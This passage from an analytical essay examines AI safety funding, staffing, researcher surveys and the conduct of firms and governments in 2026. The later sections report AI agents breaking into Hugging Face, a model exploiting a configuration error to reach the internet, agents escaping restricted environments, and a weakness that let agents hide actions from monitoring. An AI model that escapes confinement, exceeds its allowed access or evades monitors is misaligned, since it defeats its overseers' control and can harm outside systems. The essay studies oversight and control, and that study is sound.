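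Estimates of companies' safety staff differ even more. In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. A later account of the column gives a total of 373 people, about 3.4% of the staff at four laboratories. It also cites reports of roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The 2025 list includes only 25 at OpenAI, 10 of them in governance. OpenAI may have hired more people in between, but much of the eightfold difference could come from what each source counts as safety work. A company could describe jobs as different as content moderation, alignment research and lobbying as safety.

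Counting papers avoids guessing who works where. A 2026 project used a language model to classify papers by their titles and abstracts, covering all 55,794 accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. It identified 2,328 as AI safety papers. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although one of the three conferences had not yet taken place that year.

The table compares these papers with the technical headcount, adding up the staff of organisations still active in 2025.

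| Research area | Staff, 2025 | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | About 120 | 657 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities and behaviour | 100 | 55 |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned system could do) | 11 | 9 |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 11 | 45 |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theories of goal-directed systems) | 8 | 27 |

Testing for dangerous capabilities employs almost as many people on this list as interpretability does, though it looks like a small field if you count only papers. Testers often publish their findings as reports, and much other safety work appears on blogs or at workshops. Anyone who finds nine conference papers on control should therefore check those sources before concluding that hardly anyone studies it.

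The papers also show that the headcount misses much of the work. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers that the project could check had one. Most of the growth came from people outside the organisations that a list of safety employers would include.

These numbers somewhat support the idea that private rewards shape what gets studied. There are 457 papers on alignment training, which also makes products more useful, and two on the welfare of AI systems. But the largest area is interpretability, whose commercial value is less obvious. Academics may choose it because it is interesting or doesn't require a large budget.

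Researchers have also tried to measure safety's share of what companies publish. *How much of AI labs research is safety* used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. But safety's share of publications may not reflect its share of effort. If a company stops publishing its capabilities work to keep it from competitors, safety will make up more of its publications even if the same number of people work on it.

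### Counting money

Spending has grown much faster than the number of people. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation, the largest funder in the field, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The foundation expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $160 million for one new alignment organisation.

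Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares funders, using their public records, statements and job advertisements. Manifund is itself a small funder.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
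| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |

The total is about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. It counts some money twice because some funders give to others that make their own grants, though Manifund doubts that this changes the overall picture much. The 2026 figures are expected amounts, and some rest on weak evidence. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI grants by November. The figure for Longview comes from a recruitment page that Longview has since removed.

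Even the figures for 2025 depend on which grants are counted. Manifund's total for Coefficient Giving is $58 million higher than the foundation's own because Manifund counts every grant from two funds. That difference nearly equals the second-largest funder's total giving that year.

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the 2025 total and will probably supply about 54% in 2026. It resembles the large eleventh developer from the earlier example, except that it gives the money away for the public benefit. Smaller donors may still rely on it to fund the work, and researchers could lose much of their funding if it changed its mind.

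None of these totals includes what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Comparing safety spending with capabilities spending would require that figure, as well as a decision about how to classify methods that serve both purposes, such as RLHF.

Money may no longer be the main limit on AI safety work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over several years, but that very few people can find and assess projects for them. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving could expect to direct more than $30 million in the first year. The post is a job advertisement, so it may overstate the shortage, but others in the field describe a similar one. Training fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the entire 2025 headcount, and employers say they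 lack experienced researchers to supervise them. A senior researcher who starts working on a neglected scenario may therefore contribute more than a large grant would.

### What safety researchers expect and want

In February 2026, organisers of a meeting on existential risk surveyed attendees, and 59 let them publish their answers. The median respondent gave a 25% chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

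The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems. The answer was clearest for AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize power. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on it. On average, respondents wanted slightly less work on takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more and those who expected it later leaned towards less.

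When the organisers asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources, the leading answers were advocacy, policy and governance, campaigns aimed at companies, and US-China relations. Technical safety research came tenth of 14 options, chosen by 15% of respondents.

One attendee objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a particular set of views, then given them essays that promoted work on human takeover. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had largely determined which essays were prominent, and that many people had formed their opinions earlier. The wording of the question may be a bigger problem, because some respondents seem to have interpreted "more" as a larger budget for everything, while others assumed a fixed budget, and only the second group's answers show what they would cut.

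A 2023 survey of people outside this group produced much later estimates. In it, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would be able to do all human work. The middle half of their median dates ran from about 2045 to some time after 2120, compared with 2031 to 2036 for AGI in the 2026 survey. That survey used a definition that is easier to meet and followed more than two years of rapid progress, but the choice of respondents probably matters too. People who expect AI to be dangerous and to arrive soon are more likely to work on AI safety.

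*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophic risks. This may be because learning about the field makes people more worried, or because people who are already worried are more inclined to learn about it.

The most systematic survey of specific technical topics is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), in which 53 of 515 invited researchers rated topics from a list of 105. Respondents scored topics from 1 to 5 on importance (how much solving the topic would reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (how much progress an extra $10 million would buy in two years). A topic's "promise" was the product of its two average scores.

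| Topic | Ratings for importance | Promise (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 3 | 21.25 |
| Testing whether AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction | 3 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4 | 19.13 |

The exact order means little, because so few people rated each topic. If one of the three people who gave the top topic full marks for importance had given it a 4, it would have dropped to third place. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results only as a rough guide. They also recruited many respondents who were lead authors on papers about the listed topics, and who have an obvious reason to consider their own topic important.

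The survey favours work that produces results quickly, since a project that needs ten years will score badly on a two-year test of progress. Eight topics scored well on importance but poorly on tractability, including several ways of securing AI systems and attempts to find information that a model contains but leaves out of its answers. Someone who expects AI to arrive late might reasonably start with these topics. The survey did not measure how many people already work on each topic, so a high score does not show that a topic is neglected.

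### Dickens on what is neglected

Dickens focused on neglected work in a 2025 report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. He recommended talking to policymakers about existential risk, drafting legislation to reduce it, persuading developers to train AI models to consider animals' interests, and planning for animal welfare after AI transforms society.

Most of the case for these projects rests on his judgement. He believes technical research gets much more money than policy work, but says he made no serious attempt to measure either. He also believes that timelines are probably not long, that advocacy is unlikely to backfire if done carefully, and that policy has better prospects than technical research. He wrote the report in three months with no background in policy. He examined only advocacy and animals closely, so the report can't establish that they are more neglected than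 the areas he set aside.

His data are more limited. He compiled a list of 77 organisations and cited another person's estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates. According to the report's summary, work on putting safety ideas into practice gets less than 10% as much funding as research, though this is a quick estimate.

The 2025 headcount provides a partial check on Dickens's claim that advocates are relatively few, and supports it. Of 489 non-technical staff, it classes 161 as working for research organisations and 79 as working for advocacy organisations, a ratio of about two to one. Most of the others work for governance organisations, many of which also do research, so the true ratio could easily be three to one or higher. These figures don't show whether the world needs more advocates, since one good advocate might be able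 to use the work of several researchers.

His argument about animals resembles the allocation rule with logarithmic returns. He supposes a 20% chance that AI aligned with human values will still turn out badly for animals. Because work on this problem gets far less than 20% of AI safety funding, he infers that an extra dollar does more good there. This follows only if a bad outcome for animals would be about as bad as the disasters the rest of the field tries to prevent, and the work is about as likely to succeed.

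### Whether one scenario gets too much attention

The economist Robin Hanson has criticised people who think about the future for focusing too much on one AI scenario, in which a system rapidly becomes powerful and escapes human control. On this view, other scenarios are more neglected, and some of the people studying loss of control would do more good by studying those.

A scenario can take up too large a share of a small group's attention and still get too little of the world's. Suppose 1,000 people study the long-term future, 700 of them study loss of control, and the ideal share for that scenario is 30%. The group could reach 30% by moving 400 people to other scenarios, or by keeping all 700 where they are and recruiting about 1,330 more people to study the other scenarios. If safety research is a public good that the world undersupplies, recruiting is better where it is possible. But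 experienced researchers are scarce, so in the short run a new project on one scenario often takes people from another.

In the 2026 survey, people in the field wanted more work on human takeover and slightly less on takeover by misaligned AI, which suggests that they partly share Hanson's concern. It is hard to tell from the existing counts whether they or Hanson are right about the current balance.

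### Counts by research area are not counts by scenario

An interpretability researcher could be preparing for a laboratory that has six months to make its AI safe or for a moratorium that lasts 20 years. Either would count as one person in interpretability, so the headcount of about 120 doesn't show how many are preparing for early or late arrival.

People who know the field well disagree about how effort is split between early and late arrival of transformative AI. Ord suspects that it leans heavily towards early arrival, while Dickens's report describes much current safety work as most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away. They may mean different things, since a researcher can intend to help with early AI but choose a project that will finish too late. The disagreement still matters to anyone looking for neglected work. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely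 and returns are logarithmic. If 80% of effort is on early arrival, an extra person does four times as much good working on late arrival, and the reverse is true if only 20% is.

Settling this would require information about individual projects:

- how many people work on the project and what it costs;
- when its results will be ready to use;
- which scenarios they would help in, and by how much;
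- who would have to adopt them, such as a company or a government.

A project that helps in several scenarios should count towards each of them, in proportion to how useful it would be there. Researchers' own answers would need checking, because people who want funding have a reason to claim their work is useful in every future. An outside reviewer could ask what the project's staff would have done differently if they had been certain that AI would arrive in 2028, or in 2045.

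The survey could use a random sample of 200 projects to estimate the share preparing mainly for early arrival to within about seven percentage points. Compiling a complete list to sample from would be harder, because so many safety papers now come from outside the known organisations.

Funders could collect much of this information by adding a few questions to their application forms. Coefficient Giving already divides some of its work by scenario. In 2025 it set up a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while its other AI teams specialise by topic and hedge across timelines. If it published how much money went to each scenario, researchers would know much better what the field's largest funder leaves uncovered.

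## What firms and governments have done

The recent conduct of companies and governments gives some evidence of whether they will share what they learn about safety or give up an advantage, which budgets and headcounts don't show. If the theory of public goods is a good guide, we should expect companies to share safety knowledge mainly when it doesn't help their rivals compete, and to slow down mainly when their rivals do too or when going ahead would hurt the company itself. We should expect governments to find it easier to agree on a common procedure than to limit their own ambitions.

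### Shared knowledge

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an AI Safety Project, an international collaboration on technical safety research modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, an international fusion project. The collaboration would recruit leading researchers and give them computing power, engineers and access to companies' most advanced models. Ho and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, noted that safety may be underfunded because it is a public good. The collaboration would let countries and companies pool their contributions.

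They also suggested a way to discourage free-riding. The project would publish its safety findings, but members could jointly own its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. A country that stayed out would still benefit from the safety research but wouldn't get a share of the inventions or cheap licenses, so it would have a private reason to help pay for a public good.

Ho and colleagues were unsure whether the project would be the best way to make progress. Companies might refuse to share their models, because participants could copy a model's weights or work out how to build a similar one. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where dangerous systems are being built, so they suggested letting researchers hold posts at both. They also pointed out that some work needs only limited access. Researchers can design tests by sending questions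 to a model, and interpretability researchers need the weights but may not need the newest model.

Governments have cooperated on AI safety, but so far nobody has built anything as large as CERN. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States promoted an international network of AI safety institutes and worked with other countries on testing advanced models. Free-riding could explain the smaller scale, but so could companies' reluctance to give outsiders access, which more public money would not fix.

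In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for technical safety research. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and from Chinese universities and research institutes. It identifies "areas of mutual interest", where developers would benefit from sharing their work even with competitors. These include some ways of verifying claims about AI systems, standards for managing risk, risk evaluations, and thresholds at which a test result should trigger action.

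Suppose a company develops and shares a reliable test for whether a model can help criminals attack a power grid. If a rival uses the test and withholds a dangerous model, the first company is safer and has lost no customers. It would have more to lose by sharing a training method that made its product both safer and more useful.

Contributors to the Consensus took part as individuals and did not commit their employers to sharing anything, so outsiders have no promise to check. The Consensus is good evidence of what experts think rivals could share, but weak evidence of what rivals are sharing in practice. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority called it "a living document", and a second edition followed in 2026.

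OpenAI shared a security finding with other developers in October 2026. While testing its own defences, it found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by much of the web's software, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had fixed the root cause in February without knowing that it was a security problem, and released a new version only after OpenAI told them. The new version protects everyone who installs it, including OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI was looking for weaknesses in software it used itself, so it resembles the large developer that buys safety for its own benefit.

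Companies also withhold a great deal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead shows the information to outside evaluators, who publish their conclusions. This makes the conclusions a public good, though the evidence behind them remains excludable. The theory predicts the commercial secrecy, but secrecy about dangerous findings can benefit the public, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason a company had for withholding a particular document.

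### Promises to slow down

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had changed its policy to pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Under the new policy, Anthropic resembles the restrained firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which pauses when it is far enough ahead. But if two evenly matched companies both adopted this policy, neither would have to pause, however dangerous their systems became. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a company was following the policy, because they can't see how capable its rivals' unreleased models are.

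Calls for restraint grew over the following months. Employees published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development after researchers left Anthropic and voiced concerns about existential threats, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). He also promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly endorsed the idea and promised OpenAI's evaluators "employee-like access".

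Amodei's essay proposed that the whole industry slow down, and promised that Anthropic would admit evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Slowing down alone is the greater sacrifice, because a company may lose its lead, whereas admitting evaluators alone means giving up some secrecy and staff time. One would expect this difference between the proposal and the promise if companies are willing to slow down only when their rivals do too.

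OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, without asking its rivals to do the same. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI suspended training. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said the agents had found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

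The public had little means of checking these repairs. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but neither had verified this.

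### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The assessments will be a better guide to whether the access is adequate than Anthropic's own description.

OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors with different tasks.

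| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
| Goodfire | Training runs, using tools that analyse a model's internal workings | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |
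| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits on access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site, with access only to models, documents and staff that OpenAI has approved |

Many researchers complained that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over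 time.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's description of the restrictions largely matches what the assessors have published. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) is more positive about the choice of assessors and the value of their work, but also concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

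The terms still give outsiders more time than they had before. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, about 18 working days in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human's. Apollo's six people will have roughly 500 working days in total over four months.

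Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it refused, so they will know about some of the omissions.

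Employees may also be afraid to speak. In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Whoever is right, evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and the dismissals may have made employees less willing to help.

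OpenAI gave less access than Altman had promised, much as most of Barrett and Dannenberg's students contributed less than they had pledged when nobody knew how much was enough. No rule specifies how much access an evaluator needs, either. But OpenAI's lawyers and security staff could also have narrowed the terms for reasons unrelated to its rivals. Competition alone would not easily explain why Anthropic, which faces the same competitors, offered METR broader access.

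### Agreements among companies and countries

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control:

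- the company monitors its models during training and use;
- an internal team checks that the monitoring works;
- an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently;
- a committee of the company's board makes sure that someone fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it has no legal force or penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and leaves open what the auditors must test. No company's commitments depend on what the others do, but signing together assured each company that its main American rivals were accepting similar burdens. Those burdens are modest, since a company can satisfy the accord without delaying any models.

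The companies later accepted some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Outsiders can easily find out whether a company has named an auditor, but will find it much harder to tell whether the auditor saw enough to notice a serious problem.

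Even perfect compliance would leave the weakest-link problem unsolved, because the accord does not cover Chinese developers or American companies that didn't sign.

The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the countries had established it. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. They were also setting up a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

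Both topics suit competing countries. Exchanging test methods is one of the areas of mutual interest identified in Singapore, and a warning channel helps each side avoid mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Neither requires a country to build less powerful AI. But the channel depends on governments being honest. A government may prefer to conceal an accident that reveals what its systems can do, and the other side can't use a telephone line to find out.

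Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, went a little further when they met in Shenzhen in November. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes an understanding that neither country would launch a major military operation without a person's involvement. Each country's willingness to keep this promise presumably depends on the other's. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the promise. Without a text, it is hard to say what counts as a major operation, and nobody could prove that either side had broken the agreement.

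Competition continued meanwhile. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, and Bessent insisted that American laboratories had to keep their lead. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". A year earlier, Zeng and colleagues, writing for a China-led programme, had recommended a safety framework centred on the United Nations and complained that export controls were leaving less room for cooperation. The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about accidents but are far from agreeing on an institution that could limit what either of them builds.

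Free-riding is only one explanation for this. Each government may be unwilling to come second, and American officials may think the danger is small. Trump has called AI "almost completely good".

### Private reasons for restraint

A company can slow down out of self-interest. Suppose pausing to repair a weakness cuts the chance of a serious incident by two percentage points, and the incident would cost the company $10 billion in lawsuits and lost business and everyone else $90 billion. The lower risk is worth $200 million to the company, so it will accept a delay that costs it up to that much. Counting everyone's losses, a delay costing up to $2 billion would be worthwhile. A pause costing $100 million would benefit the public, but it wouldn't show that the company was willing to make a sacrifice for others.

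OpenAI's September pause in training fits this description. Agents that can escape their restrictions threaten the company's own systems, and its business depends on customers trusting it with their data. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might have a legal claim. It resumed training once it was satisfied with its own repairs. A company sincerely worried about the public might have done the same if it believed the repairs had worked, so the pause alone doesn't show OpenAI's motive.

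Legal pressure increased during the autumn. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation into several AI companies and a White House task force considering how to hold companies liable under existing laws. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

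ITPro infers that political pressure forced OpenAI to admit assessors, while Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing it. California's lawsuit is unlikely to have been the cause, although it came in the same week as OpenAI's announcement, because OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising contracts with assessors, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* appeared on 13 November. But a general fear of lawsuits may well have played a part, and OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the accord.

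Self-interest can be a good reason to be careful. If the law made the company in the example pay for all the harm it caused, the company would accept the full $2 billion delay even if it cared about no one else. But liability can't motivate that much care when a disaster would cost more than the company owns or leave no court to hear the case. In those cases, something other than self-interest has to motivate restraint.

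These few cases are too similar to show which motives drove the companies. Most of them followed the same break-in, involved the same two American companies and took place within a few months. There is no comparison group of companies that had an equally alarming accident but no competitors. Some safety effort is also consistent with the theory, which predicts too little effort rather than none. But OpenAI paused alone, and Anthropic gave METR access before its rivals did, which refutes the stronger claim that companies make sacrifices for safety only when the law or an agreement with their rivals requires it.

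The evidence would be stronger if a company that was behind its competitors paused because of a danger that threatened the public more than the company. None of the pauses or promises here fits that description, and Anthropic's February policy specifically excuses it from pausing in such a case.

### The scenarios these actions prepare for

Most of this activity prepares for a future in which today's American companies build dangerous AI soon and governments mostly do not intervene. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this scenario Light-Touch. It includes Greenblatt's Plans C and D, in which safety depends on a company or a small team inside it. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, METR's first assessment covers a single training run, and the accord's deadlines fall within two months of the December meeting. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, this work could affect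 how the leading companies handle it.

If advanced AI arrives in 2035 instead, the findings about particular models will be out of date, but evaluators will have gained experience and companies may have become used to their presence. The Safety Project was better suited to that future, because an institution on the scale of CERN takes many years to build and can outlast individual companies.

The channel between Washington and Beijing could help in several scenarios. If countries were threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects, a prompt warning might keep an accident from starting a war. The channel could also be a small first step towards the close cooperation in Greenblatt's Plan A. But that plan, like an international halt, requires countries to check what others are building in their data centres, and neither the accord nor the dialogue provides a way to do that. Researchers who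 can work out how to make such checks without exposing military or commercial secrets would be preparing for scenarios that these promises largely don't cover.
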